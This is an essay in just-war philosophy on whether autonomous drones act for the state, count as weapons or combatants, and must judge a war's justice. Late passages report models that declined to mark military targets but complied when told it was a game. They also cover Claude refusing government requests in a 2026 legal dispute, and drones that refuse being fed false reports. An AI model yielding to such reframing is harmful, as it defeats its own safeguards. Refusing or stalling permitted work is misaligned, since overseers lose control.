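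The better reply is that the organ argument doesn't depend on the law. Its first two premises are that groups can be agents and that they act through their parts, and List and Pettit's reasons for the first have nothing to do with who should pay. The law shows that institutions can apply such a view to soldiers and officials, and the law may even depend on it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, discusses his proposal that legal representatives should take over full responsibility when an AI system can't bear it. It argues that such transfers are plausible only where there is already an independent justification for holding the group responsible. If the drone's attack really was A's act, that would be such a justification.

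This reply works for the attack on the bridge but is less successful for the attack in C. Suppose a man swings a hammer at a nail and hits his neighbour's thumb. He has hit the thumb, even though he didn't mean to. If a seizure throws his arm against a lamp, he hasn't broken the lamp in the same sense, although we might still ask him to pay for it. The drone's attack in C to block B's army resembles the hammer blow, because the drone was pursuing A's aim in a way that A had forbidden. But if a flaw in training had made the drone prone to destroying bridges for no military reason, and it had bombed one in C that no army could use, no aim or judgment of A's would explain the attack. That case would look more like the seizure.

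Article 7 could apply to both attacks, but the second premise, that a state acts when a part carries out its function, seems to cover only the first. The same problem arises for a pilot who bombs a village out of private hatred. A collectivist could revise the premise to say that a state does whatever its organs do while they are on duty. This would match the law, but the most obvious reason for it is that states shouldn't escape the consequences of arming people and machines they can't control. That is a reason to hold A liable, but it doesn't settle whether A acted.

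## Whether an organ of the state is a weapon

Even if A really did bomb the bridge through its drone, a defender of the organ view can't conclude from this that the drone is just a weapon, and so needs no permission of its own and has no duties to break. A could also have bombed the bridge through its pilot, and she is a combatant.

We could try to rescue the inference by saying that soldiers are weapons too. Augustine came close to this in the *City of God* (Book I, chapter 21), when discussing exceptions to the commandment against killing. He wrote that someone who kills on the orders of an authority he must serve is like a sword in its user's hand, and is not himself the killer. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, credits Walzer with the similar idea that combatants are the human instruments of the state.

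But Augustine was explaining who is responsible for the death, and his comparison of the soldier to a sword doesn't extend much further. A few chapters later he adds that a soldier who refuses such an order is guilty of disobedience. So even in Augustine's view, the soldier, unlike a sword, has a duty he could break.

### Members and equipment

An army has members, who act for it in roles that carry permissions and duties, and equipment, which the members use. A court could ask whether a pilot who bombed a hospital had broken a rule that applied to her. A missile that hit the hospital would not have broken any rule, though the court could ask whether it had failed and whether its operator should have fired it.

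The drone resembles a member of the army in that it does a job A could have given to an officer. But something can make choices for an army without being a member of it. Lundgren and Wood mention combat dogs, along with American research during the Second World War into using bats to carry incendiary devices to Japan. A combat dog chooses whom to bite, and it may be much better than its handler at finding a hidden gunman. But if it mauls a surrendering soldier, he has a complaint against the handler, not the dog.

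We also can't tell whether the drone is a weapon just from what it is for. Leveringhaus defines weapons as things that people specifically designed to inflict harm on another party, which excludes a butter knife even if somebody stabs you with it. He thinks autonomous weapons are self-evidently weapons, and the drone fits his definition. But human clones that A designed to kill would fit it too, and Lundgren and Wood, who use clones to criticise a definition that refers to "artificial" agents, say that a clone would be a combatant with all the usual rights and responsibilities. So we have to add that a weapon has no permissions or duties, and then ask whether the drone has any.

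### Whose attack it was

If the drone is equipment, someone else must have carried out the attack. In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta (2024) argues that the attacker in law is always the user, meaning the operator or the commander who decides to use the weapon.

The war crimes she discusses consist of an act, such as launching an attack, and the circumstances that make it criminal, such as the people attacked being civilians. The commander launches an attack when he sends the drone, even though its software identifies and selects the target. If a malfunction makes the drone hit a village, he has still launched an attack. The malfunction is relevant only to whether he had the required state of mind.

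Gaeta also considers whether the drone itself could perform the act. Some criminal lawyers count any physical movement as an act, whether or not anybody willed it, so a robot acts when it moves its arm, even if a human is controlling the arm remotely. This standard is too loose, because it would make the missile an agent too. Traditional theories require a willed bodily movement, which critics of machine liability say AI systems can't perform because their behaviour comes from an algorithm that somebody else set up. Another theory is based on an act's social significance, and one of the writers Gaeta cites thinks AI systems are still "too young" to have enough of it. If that theory is right, machines might come to perform acts just because people had started treating them as actors.

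Gaeta reaches a similar conclusion about the state. She argues that the armed forces are an organ of the state, so their attacks are the state's acts whatever weapons they use. She is replying to the legal scholar Bérénice Boutin, who thinks that when nobody can intervene in an autonomous attack, human conduct is too weakly linked to any resulting breach of law for the breach to count as the state's act. Boutin proposes treating the weapon as operating under the state's direction and control.

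Gaeta points out that Boutin finds a strong enough link in two cases that look similar, one where an operator can cancel the attack but has little real opportunity to do so, and another where an operator almost inevitably follows the machine's advice. In both, Boutin relies on earlier decisions by the people who authorised the system, and it is hard to see why such decisions stop being enough when there is no operator. Gaeta also denies that the link has to be causal. Roberto Ago, whose reports shaped the rules on state responsibility, held that attributing an act to a state has nothing to do with natural causality. Attribution depends on whether the people involved were performing a function of the state.

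If Gaeta is right, I understated neutral state C's case over the drone that crossed its border and bombed a bridge there. C wouldn't have to show that the drone is a state organ, because she thinks unintended strikes in the course of an attack are attributable to the state that launched it, whatever caused them. She worries that states could otherwise escape responsibility by blaming software that nobody can explain.

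Gaeta concludes that autonomous weapons, however advanced, are only "tools" of their users. This leaves much less legal reason to call the drone an organ, since A is responsible anyway. But if attribution is a matter of what the law assigns to whom, it can't settle whether the commander or the drone chose, in the morally relevant sense, to kill the soldiers.

### What Walzer and Kutz require of a soldier

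On Walzer's theory, the pilot may kill because she has allowed herself to be made dangerous and has given up her immunity from attack in return for a licence to kill. Barry and Christie quote him as saying, "You can't kill unless you are prepared to die". The drone is dangerous, but it can't make this exchange because it has no immunity to give up and no life to lose.

Suppose instead that A takes an AI that used to schedule freight trains, retrains it and gives it missiles. This is more like conscripting a railway clerk, particularly if the AI can refuse some requests. It is debatable whether the AI allowed A to make it dangerous. But Walzer's exchange also requires that, before the war, the AI had a right not to be attacked, as even the most reluctant conscript did. Being able to refuse requests doesn't by itself give an AI that right.

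On Kutz's theory, the question is whether the drone has a participatory intention. The drone has a goal, and on List's account of agency, an internal state that functions as a goal may be enough for an ordinary intention. But to intend to do its part, the drone would have to represent A's campaign as something it was carrying out with others, and it seems to represent only a river, some bridges and an army.

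A swarm of drones comes closer to meeting the condition. Each drone might leave one end of the bridge alone because another drone was attacking it, and take over if that drone was shot down. To an observer, each would seem to be doing its part. Bazargan's version of the condition might be even easier to satisfy, because he requires only an intention to act according to one's role.

This functional equivalent is probably good enough if we only want to predict what the swarm will do. But Kutz uses participatory intentions to explain why soldiers share responsibility for what their group does and why the enemy may not punish them for fighting. Barry and Christie quote him as deriving the soldier's privilege from "individual commitments to the collective". A drone that broke away from the swarm would have malfunctioned, but it wouldn't have broken a commitment to the others.

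Immunity from punishment would also be useless to the drone. If B's soldiers capture it, they can take it apart without asking whether A's war was clearly unjust. So a drone could coordinate perfectly with the rest of the swarm and still not be a combatant in Kutz's sense.

### Boxers

Benbaji thinks that soldiers accept the rules of war by a tacit contract, much as boxers accept the rules of boxing. A boxer who steps into the ring waives his right not to be hit and gains a privilege to hit his opponent. We can presume that both boxers accept these rules, even if they never say so, because they regard the rules as fair and mutually beneficial. On this view, the pilot and the soldiers on the bridge may attack each other even though her war is unjust.

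Barry and Christie doubt that soldiers accept these rules the way boxers do. Boxers sign contracts before a fight, and they touch gloves even before informal sparring, because relying on unspoken consent would be dangerous. Soldiers are also under pressure to accept the rules, since the alternative is total war, not peace. McMahan adds that a country under attack is more like a man having a picnic in the ring with his family when a boxer assaults him. This seems to describe B's soldiers well, since they did not seek a fight.

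Even if Benbaji is right about soldiers, the drone can't accept rules. Suppose a boxer stays in his dressing room and sends a punching machine into the ring. The machine has no right not to be hit, so it can't waive that right in exchange for a privilege to hit the opponent. If anyone has that privilege, it must be the boxer in the dressing room.

The opponent might object that he agreed to fight somebody he could hit back. The strength of this objection seems to depend on the rules he accepted. A defender of Benbaji could say that rules allowing machines might benefit both sides, since fewer soldiers would have to fight, and that soldiers could therefore be presumed to accept them.

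### Rights that soldiers cannot give to machines

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue that soldiers can't be understood as accepting such rules. They want to explain why many people find it worse for a robot to kill a soldier than for a human to do so from far away. Their explanation assumes that combatants are moral equals. The three don't try to convince anyone who rejects this assumption, though some of them believe it.

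Skerker and colleagues start from a duty to support just institutions, including those of other countries. A tourist has to obey a foreign police officer who is doing his job properly, because he couldn't protect the people around her if she insisted on all her rights. In their terms, she cedes some of her rights to him, so he can do things to her that would otherwise wrong her. They think volunteer soldiers similarly cede to enemy soldiers their right not to be targeted, provided those enemies follow the rules and serve a basically just state. A state can be basically just even if it is fighting an unjust war, so A might qualify.

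Soldiers don't sign anything to this effect, and they don't simply waive the right, since anybody could then kill them. They cede it only to particular people. The argument about autonomous weapons then runs as follows:

1. Soldiers cede their right not to be targeted only to beings that can bear duties.
2. An autonomous weapon can't bear duties.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects and attacks soldiers, the weapon targets them, and the person who launched it does not.
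4. So the soldiers have not ceded their right to whatever is targeting them, and the person who launched it wrongs them.

The reason for the first premise is that ceding a right gives somebody a permission. Someone with a permission can choose whether to use it, and Skerker and colleagues think that only a being that can have duties can be trusted with that choice. They say that such a being must:

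1. be able to act voluntarily and intentionally;
2. be physically free to act or not to act;
3. have a basic understanding of how its actions affect people and things;
4. be able to form a specific intention and carry it out;
5. be able to form intentions in response to reasons;
6. be able to control its impulses for the most part;
7. have morally significant interests;
8. appreciate the rights and duties that bear on its own interests and other people's;
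9. be able to judge when duty requires it to restrain the pursuit of its interests;
10. be able to weigh whether to use its own rights when this will affect others.

The first five conditions make a being capable of moral responsibility, and the others make it morally mature. Skerker and colleagues set aside the sixth because robots don't have the relevant impulses. They also set aside the tenth because, to ask whether a weapon would refrain from using its right to kill, they would have to assume it has that right.

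They allow that a future weapon might behave exactly as a responsible person would, recognising surrender and following the laws of war. But they don't think it could understand how a moral rule differs from any other rule, such as one for navigating a small boat. They argue that to see why killing someone is serious, you have to appreciate what his life means to him, and you can do this only if your own life matters to you. They doubt that a machine could have a sense of its own mortality or feel anything at all. They think it would be less able to understand the seriousness of killing than a sociopath, who at least values his own life.

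Skerker and colleagues say that an enemy would also wrong soldiers by attacking them with trained dogs, children or sadistic sociopaths. This is awkward if A's pilot is a sociopath who takes no pleasure in killing and follows every rule. The soldiers she bombs would seem to have a complaint that they wouldn't have if another pilot had dropped the same bomb, even though they could never tell the difference.

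### The commander's reply

The most natural objection is to the third premise. The commander can bear duties, and B's soldiers have ceded their right to him as much as to the pilot. If he may kill them with a missile, it seems he may also kill them with a drone.

Skerker and colleagues agree about the missile, because an officer who fires one has selected its target himself. They think launching an autonomous weapon is more like an accountant sending a client's papers to another firm. The client gave her permission to read them, but not to pass that job to someone else. Similarly, an executive negotiating a deal can't hand her authority to her seven-year-old daughter.

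The accountant example works because people at the other firm will read the papers. If the accountant had used software on her own computer to add up the figures, her client's privacy would be intact. He might complain that she was careless if she never checked the result, but not that she had violated his privacy. So the example supports the third premise only if the drone is more like another firm than like accounting software, which is the question at issue.

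Skerker and colleagues also consider a dilemma from a reviewer. A weapon too simple to follow the moral rules of war is only a means by which its user kills, but one sophisticated enough to follow them must be a moral agent, and soldiers could cede their rights to it. They accept the reviewer's point about simple weapons, which may mean that their argument doesn't apply to the drone at the bridge, since nothing in the story suggests that it could recognise a surrender.

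They reject the claim about sophisticated weapons. A soldier can break the rules because he mistakes a camera for a gun, because he is tired and misses, or because he misjudges what matters morally. A machine that can't make moral judgments might still follow the rules better than he does, just by seeing more clearly and missing less often.

This is a good answer to the claim that a sophisticated weapon must be a moral agent. But it doesn't show that the commander isn't targeting anyone. When he tells the drone to stop B's army from crossing the river, he has chosen whom to attack and left the drone to choose where. If he gave the pilot the same order, we would naturally say that both had targeted the soldiers.

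Skerker and colleagues make a similar point in reply to Robillard, who holds designers responsible for what a weapon does. They argue that soldiers have a reciprocal relationship with the people who decide to use a weapon, not with its designers. Otherwise, soldiers might be allowed to kill a retired engineer because she had worked on an enemy aircraft thirty years earlier. The commander is one of the people who decide to use the drone, so the relationship seems to include him.

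The commander's reply gets weaker as his orders get vaguer. If he launched a hundred drones with instructions to weaken B's army over the next month, it would be a stretch to say that he had targeted whichever soldiers they killed in the last week. This is a particular problem for defenders of the organ view, who distinguished the drone from a missile by saying that it forms judgments on A's behalf. The more of these judgments are about whom to kill, the less they can say that the commander did the targeting.

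They might reply that A did the targeting, and that B's soldiers ceded their right to A and not to any particular person. But then A must be able to bear duties. List thinks a well-run organisation can, because it has procedures for asking whether an action is permissible. If such procedures are enough, bearing duties doesn't require a fear of death or any other feeling, and Skerker and colleagues lose their main reason for denying that a machine could bear them. If the procedures aren't enough, the soldiers can't have ceded anything to A, and the permission must belong to the people who serve it.

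I think the commander's reply succeeds for the attack on the bridge, because his order was narrow, he knew people would die, and he could have decided not to give it. The reply would not succeed for every drone that acts for A.

### What governments call these systems

Governments classify these systems as weapons no matter how much the systems choose for themselves. Lundgren and Wood report that the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has agreed on a definition that largely follows the American one but covers only systems that can attack in a way that kills people. They think this is still too broad, because it could include a system that only shoots down missiles, since the falling debris could kill people.

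Some other official definitions don't separate soldiers from machines. The British defence ministry used to reserve "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which describes a soldier better than any drone. Lundgren and Wood suspect the ministry chose such a strict definition so it could deny having autonomous weapons, and note that it has since relaxed the definition. NATO's definition of a weapon system includes the personnel needed to run it, so an aircraft's pilot is part of the weapon system.

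Lundgren and Wood accept that one can view soldiers as subsystems of a larger military system. They object only to calling the soldiers themselves autonomous weapon systems. This seems right, since a pilot still has her duties when a planner treats her as part of a system.

States are negotiating about these systems under the CCW, the UN weapons convention, whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the conference gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether that instrument should be legally binding. The conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

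The main disagreement is therefore about how strictly to limit these weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. So calling the drone a weapon doesn't show that A may use it. The argument of Skerker and colleagues, if it works, is a reason to ban some autonomous weapons, as blinding lasers are banned.

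However, a ban on targeting people might not cover the drone, because its target was a bridge. Leveringhaus points out that weapons can kill people on purpose or as a side effect, and he expects armed forces to be more interested in autonomous weapons that attack targets such as tanks and submarines. Skerker and colleagues would object even to deaths caused as a side effect. They think civilians accept the risk of dying in an attack on something else only if whoever weighs their lives against the military advantage understands what those lives are worth.

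### Three kinds of AI

The answers so far depend on what kind of AI A is using. It might have no agency, like software that keeps a missile on course. It might have functional agency, pursuing goals based on its representations of the world and perhaps imitating moral judgment, but without being able to understand moral reasons. Or it might be a full moral agent, with interests of its own and the ability to act on moral reasons.

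| | No agency | Functional agency | Full moral agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| McMahan | Weapon | Weapon, unless it has moral standing | Combatant, liable if it is responsible for an unjust threat |
| Walzer | Weapon | Weapon, since it has no immunity to exchange | Combatant, if it allows itself to be made dangerous |
| Kutz | Weapon | Weapon, even if it coordinates with others | Combatant, if it intends to do its part |
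| Bazargan | Weapon | Weapon, since it did not willingly take on its role | Combatant, liable as an accomplice if it willingly serves an unjust cause |
| Benbaji | Weapon | Weapon, since it cannot accept the rules | Combatant, if it accepts the rules |
| Skerker and colleagues | Weapon | Weapon that nobody may use to target people | Combatant, if it meets their conditions |

McMahan's exception is for an AI in the position of the Implacable Pursuer, which would be neither liable to attack nor a mere weapon.

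Most of these entries are inferences, since these philosophers wrote mainly about human soldiers. But none of the theories classifies the AI by whether it acts for A. The AI could be an organ of A in either the second or the third column, yet it would be a weapon in the second and a combatant in the third. If A ever had an AI of the third kind, A would have to treat it as it treats the pilot, and B's soldiers would have to let it surrender.

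## Whether an AI acting for the state must assess the cause

The drone at the bridge can't have duties, so it has no duty to assess whether A's war is just. The same would be true if a criminal gang had launched it. A defender of the organ view might want to make the stronger claim that military AI may ignore the cause because it acts for a state. But the pilot acts for a state too, so this claim depends on an older argument about whether soldiers may let their rulers judge whether a war is just.

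### Reasons to leave the question to the state

Thomas Hobbes gave an extreme version of the argument in *De Cive* (chapter XII, section 2). He thought it seditious to teach that subjects sin when they obey commands that seem unjust to them. If a ruler orders an unjust war, the sin is the ruler's. A subject who fights in it does nothing wrong, even if she believes the war is unjust. She does wrong if she refuses, because she is then claiming to judge what is just, which Hobbes thought only the ruler may do.

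McMahan summarises a more moderate argument by Daniel Zupan. People can't act together as a political community unless they set up authorities and obey them, so they hand over some of their freedom to decide for themselves, especially about using force against other communities. On this view, the pilot may fly because she has rightly let the state's judgment about war replace her own, and B's gunners can give the same justification.

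McMahan replies that smaller groups can bind their members in this way too. A member of a club may have to go along with a vote she lost, but nobody thinks she must do something seriously wrong because the others voted for it. If her refusal harms the club, the club has to accept that harm, because its procedure went wrong. A contributor to a Boston Review forum on McMahan's work makes a similar point about soldiers' oaths. A son promises his dying father that he will carry out the wishes in a sealed envelope. He opens it and finds a request to hire a hit man to kill some former neighbours. The son made his promise in good faith, but he obviously doesn't have to arrange the murders.

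In both examples, the person knows that what the others want is wrong. Deference is more attractive when she doesn't know and somebody else is better placed to find out. David Estlund's defence of deference relies on this. Barry and Christie quote him as saying that a soldier shouldn't substitute his own verdict when the state's institutions are "duly looking after the question whether the war is just". *Democratic Duty and the Moral Dilemmas of Soldiers* (Ryan 2011) explains that, for Estlund, a democracy's mistaken decision obliges soldiers to fight only if the mistake was honest and not too unreasonable. Suppose A's parliament voted for the invasion after seriously debating honest but false reports that B was about to attack. Estlund might then say that the pilot should fly. If ministers invented the reports because they wanted B's land, his condition isn't met.

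Ryan also sets out an argument that doesn't depend on how the state reached its decision about a particular war. He calls it the argument to democratic duty, and thinks it explains why many Americans honour soldiers who fight in wars that they themselves consider unjust:

1. A democracy's military and political institutions protect its citizens and their deepest values.
2. These institutions sometimes go wrong, but they generally go to war for just reasons.
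3. If soldiers refused to fight in particular wars, this could damage the country's ability to fight at all.
4. So soldiers should fight even in the occasional unjust war, in order to preserve institutions that usually fight just ones.

In this argument, an unjust war is rather like a pointless battle in a just war. The Battle of New Orleans, for example, took place after American and British negotiators had signed a peace treaty, but an army couldn't function if its soldiers decided for themselves which battles were worth fighting. The comparison seems weak, because the people on the other side of a pointless battle are usually still fighting for an unjust cause, whereas everyone a soldier kills in an unjust war may be innocent. Ryan recognises this problem and doesn't conclude that the soldier is blameless. He thinks that her duties to democratic institutions conflict with her personal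 duty not to kill unjustly, that a right of conscientious objection can't resolve the conflict, and that this is a reason to abolish war.

The claim that democracies usually fight just wars also depends on who bears the burdens of war. One argument for the claim, which goes back to Kant and Thomas Paine, is that citizens will be careful about going to war if they have to fight and pay for it. Ryan thinks the United States has increasingly separated its citizens from these burdens. Drones would separate them further. Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, discuss Noel Sharkey's worry that states will have fewer disincentives to start wars if fewer of their soldiers die. They also mention Peter Asaro's concern that autonomous weapons could help supply the propaganda that democratic leaders need to win over a reluctant public.

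Blanchard and Taddeo answer that these worries confuse the moral requirement that war be a last resort with a weapon's effect on political decisions. A war fought with drones can still be a last resort. This is a reasonable defence of the weapons, but it doesn't help the argument for democratic duty, which depends on a prediction about what democracies will do. If having drones leads A to fight wars it would otherwise have avoided, A's soldiers have less reason to assume that the next war is just.

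### When the injustice is clear

The sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria thought that subjects must follow their prince to war when they are unsure whether the war is just. He argued, in a passage McMahan quotes, that doubters who refuse to fight risk betraying their community to the enemy, which is much worse than fighting with doubts. But he also said that a subject must not fight in a war that seems "patently unjust", even on the prince's orders, because no authority can make it lawful to kill an innocent man.

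Zupan makes nearly the same exception. He says that a soldier who knew his war was unjust probably could not justify taking part, since he would be an accomplice to something like mass murder. Kutz would let the victims of a clearly unjust war punish the soldiers who fought in it. Of the defenders of deference discussed so far, only Hobbes would tell the pilot to fly when she knows that A merely wants the land.

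Zupan tries to limit the exception by arguing that no soldier can ever be certain enough for it to apply. This sets the standard too high. A hired killer whose client says the victim is a terrorist can't defend himself by saying he was never certain she was innocent. McMahan accepts that soldiers can seldom be certain a war is unjust, but thinks they can often be highly confident of it after serious reflection.

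If the pilot must refuse when the injustice is clear, she must also be willing to notice it. She can't switch off the radio whenever a minister mentions B's farmland and then claim she was in doubt. This duty is much less demanding than a duty to investigate. She doesn't have to study the history of the border or question intelligence reports she has never seen. In his lecture on the law of war, Vitoria similarly says that the prince's counsellors must examine the cause, while ordinary subjects may usually rely on them, though the evidence of injustice can be so strong that ignorance is no excuse.

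An AI with full moral agency would be in the pilot's position. Even if it could rely on A's leaders in doubtful cases, it would have to refuse when A's war was plainly a theft of land.

### How sure a soldier should be

Vitoria calls obedience the safer course in cases of doubt, but McMahan thinks refusal is safer. He imagines a man whose government has ordered him to fight in a region he knows little about. Other people in his society disagree about the war, and he finds some of their objections plausible. If he fights and the war is unjust, he will kill innocent people. If he refuses and the war is just, he will fail to protect innocent people whom the enemy kills. Most of us think that killing the innocent is considerably worse than failing to save them from other killers, so fighting carries the greater moral risk.

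McMahan gives no figures, but we can make the argument more precise with some purely illustrative ones. Let *p* be the chance that the war is just, *K* the seriousness of killing innocent people, and *S* the seriousness of failing to protect them. The expected wrong is (1 − *p*)*K* if he fights and *pS* if he refuses. Fighting carries the smaller expected wrong only if

*p* > *K* / (*K* + *S*).

If killing is twice as bad as failing to protect, then *K* = 2 and *S* = 1. He should then fight only if he is more than two-thirds confident that the war is just, so he should refuse when the evidence is evenly balanced.

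McMahan adds that soldiers have a general reason to suspect that their war is unjust. Most just war theorists think that a war can be unjust on both sides but can't be just on both. Suppose that six wars out of ten are just on one side and four are just on neither. Of the twenty belligerents in these wars, only six, or 30%, are fighting justly. These figures are illustrative, and the 30% counts states, not soldiers. If the just side tends to have the bigger army, a randomly chosen soldier has a better than 30% chance of fighting for a just side.

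To go from 30% to two-thirds confidence that his war is just, someone needs evidence that is nearly five times as likely to turn up if the war is just as if it is unjust. His government's word is not strong enough evidence, because almost every government says its wars are just. A country's record might be strong enough. McMahan suggests that because Switzerland has been neutral for so long, a Swiss soldier ordered to fight may do better to obey.

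To include the claims of authority, let *D* be the seriousness of disobeying a legitimate state, whether or not its war is just. The soldier should then fight if *p* is greater than (*K* − *D*) / (*K* + *S*). With the same figures as before, Vitoria's advice is right for evenly balanced cases if *D* is more than 0.5. For a soldier who thinks there is only a 30% chance that his war is just, *D* would have to be more than 1.1. Disobedience would then be worse than failing to protect innocent people from being killed, and more than half as bad as killing them. Hobbes's view amounts to setting *D* at 2 or more, so that a soldier should fight even when certain that the war is unjust.

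So McMahan's argument shows how much soldiers' obedience to their state would have to matter to justify fighting, without refuting the claim that they owe it. A defender of deference could reasonably think it matters enough when the reasons for and against fighting are evenly balanced, at least in a democracy that had examined the question honestly. It is much harder to believe that it matters enough when the war is probably unjust.

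### Copies that refuse together

A's engineers might want to build this caution into their drones. Asaro has considered robots that refuse to fight in unjust wars. Such a robot wouldn't need a conscience, only a rule for when to stop, and its refusals could still save lives. But the best rule for the drones may differ from the best one for a soldier.

McMahan's reply to Vitoria assumes that the soldier refuses alone. One man's refusal will hardly affect the outcome of a war, and McMahan thinks that large numbers of people are unlikely to refuse unless the war is grossly unjust. But copies of the same AI with the same information will probably all refuse or all obey. If B defended the bridge with such drones and they wrongly concluded that B's cause was unjust, nobody would be left to defend it, so Vitoria's fear of betraying the community to the enemy would be realistic.

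In the illustrative figures, *S* should therefore be higher, because a mass refusal could end B's independence. But *K* may also need to be higher, because an invasion that would fail if A had to persuade thousands of pilots might succeed if all of A's drones obey.

| | *K* | *S* | Fight only if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One soldier | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Copies whose refusal would lose a just war | 2 | 6 | 25% |
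| Copies whose obedience would also win an unjust war | 12 | 6 | 67% |

If only *S* rises, even an AI that started from McMahan's suspicion of governments should fight, but if both rise in proportion, nothing changes. So the fact that copies act together doesn't by itself support obedience. That depends on whether it would be worse for all of a country's drones to abandon a just war or to carry out an unjust one.

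Copying also makes errors more dangerous. If a hundred pilots each have a 70% chance of judging the cause correctly, and their errors are independent, about seventy would fight in a just war and about thirty in an unjust one. An air force that needs at least half its pilots would almost certainly have enough for the just war and too few for the unjust one. A hundred copies of an AI with the same 70% accuracy would all reach the same judgment, so they would refuse to fight in three in ten just wars and would fight in three in ten unjust ones.

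Real pilots are not this independent, because they went to similar schools and heard the same speeches. But soldiers have sometimes refused orders in large enough numbers to matter. Ryan recalls that half the French army mutinied in 1917 against attacks they considered senseless, and that a mutiny in the German fleet the following year helped convince Germany's leaders to end the war. He also notes that these refusals came at the end of the war, not at the start. Human disobedience is a slow and unreliable check on unjust wars, but a state that replaced its soldiers with obedient copies of an AI would have no such check in the field.

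### What the state tells its AI

Zupan compares soldiers to two teams of police officers whose chief has deceived each team into thinking that the other is a threat. If they shoot at each other, it seems unfair to say that either team acts wrongly. McMahan agrees about the police, but only because police chiefs almost never do this. Governments, however, often conceal facts, invent evidence and bully the press, and most people who fight in unjust wars believe that their war is just. A soldier who knows this has no good reason to assume that he is an exception.

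An AI might know this about governments as well, if its training data included enough history. But a soldier can check what his government tells him against other sources. He may have relatives abroad, read foreign newspapers, or, on the way to the front, see refugees whose stories don't match the official one. The drone gets its maps, reports and orders from A. If A wants to use it in an unjust war, A can tell it that B attacked first, or that the operation is an exercise. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that, in tests by the evaluation firm Vals AI, some models that had declined to mark military targets in images complied when the researchers said it was a game.

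A drone that could refuse to fight would offer the least protection against the governments that most need restraining, because a dishonest government would change the information it was given or retrain it. An honest government that had made a mistake might learn something from the refusal.

The enemy could also exploit the refusal. If B's drones were built to stop fighting when B's cause seemed unjust, A's hackers could send them false reports of massacres by B's army. B would therefore have a good reason to leave out such a rule even though its cause was just. A human gunner can be deceived too, but A would have to deceive many gunners separately, and they could compare what they had seen.

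These problems are less serious before a war starts. Ministers, legislators and judges have more time than a drone on a mission, and they can compare several sources. If a state can carefully check whether a war is just only once, it should probably do so before the war starts.

### An AI that advises on going to war

States may also use AI at that earlier stage. Toni Erskine leads a research project on AI in decisions to use force, covering both systems that advise leaders and systems that could act for them. Two of the dangers it has examined are that people defer too readily to a machine's recommendation and that nobody can explain how the machine reached it.

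Suppose A's ministers ask an AI whether B is about to attack, and it puts the probability at 80%. They order the invasion because of this answer. The AI's engineers had trained it to leave the question of whether a war is just to elected leaders, so it never mentioned that A could have moved its own troops back from the border and waited. The ministers assumed that an AI with access to all the intelligence would have raised any serious objection. Because each relied on the other, nobody assessed the cause, and the pilot has no judgment by A's leaders to defer to. Estlund's condition would fail here, even though the cabinet met, voted and kept minutes.

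Being an organ of the state doesn't excuse an AI that advises on going to war from assessing the cause. The war is the state's act, so the state has to determine whether it is just, and it can do so only through the parts that deliberate for it. The adviser is one of these parts, and assessing the case for war is the job the state gave it. This argument doesn't settle whether an AI drone must also assess the cause.

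The AI adviser may still lack moral agency and so have no duty, but the ministers do have one. They can't fulfil it by asking about B's intentions and treating the answer as settling whether A may attack. They have to find out what the AI left out, or employ someone to do so.

So collectivism moves the duty to assess the cause from the soldier to others. Even Hobbes leaves the sin of an unjust war with the ruler who orders it. For Vitoria, most of the duty falls on the prince's counsellors, and for Estlund it falls on whichever institutions decide about war. These views permit a soldier to rely on somebody else's assessment, which requires that somebody has made one.

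The pilot can't read the secret intelligence, but she can look for other signs that the cabinet assessed the cause. She can often tell whether the government published any evidence, whether the legislature debated it, and whether critics could speak without going to prison. Checking this is easier than deciding whether the war is just, and it is fair to ask this of someone who is about to kill people on the government's word. When A sends the drone in her place, the commander should check. If A also replaced the commander with software, nobody between the cabinet and the bridge would be able to notice that the cabinet hadn't assessed the cause.

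### What the Pentagon and Anthropic say about who decides

Some of these questions arose in a 2026 dispute between the U.S. government and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the main facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but refused to drop the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

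Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the company in February that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Two days later Amodei said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He added that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and said that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. By early March the government had also labelled the company a supply chain risk. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that military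 authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported.

The two sides therefore agreed that the government decides when to fight. Anthropic's restrictions limited how the Pentagon could use Claude and would have applied equally in a just war. The lawful-use clause doesn't address the justice of the cause either. A war can be unjust without breaking the law of the state that wages it, and if the same clause had governed A's drones, A's own lawyers would have decided what it covered.

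Two courts have since reached different results under different statutes. In August the California court ruled largely for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate order that excludes Anthropic from the department's supply chain. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges found it reasonable to fear that people would die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and held that the government didn't have to show malice. They cited earlier cases in which Claude had refused government requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved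 these. One judge dissented because she thought the statute did require malice.

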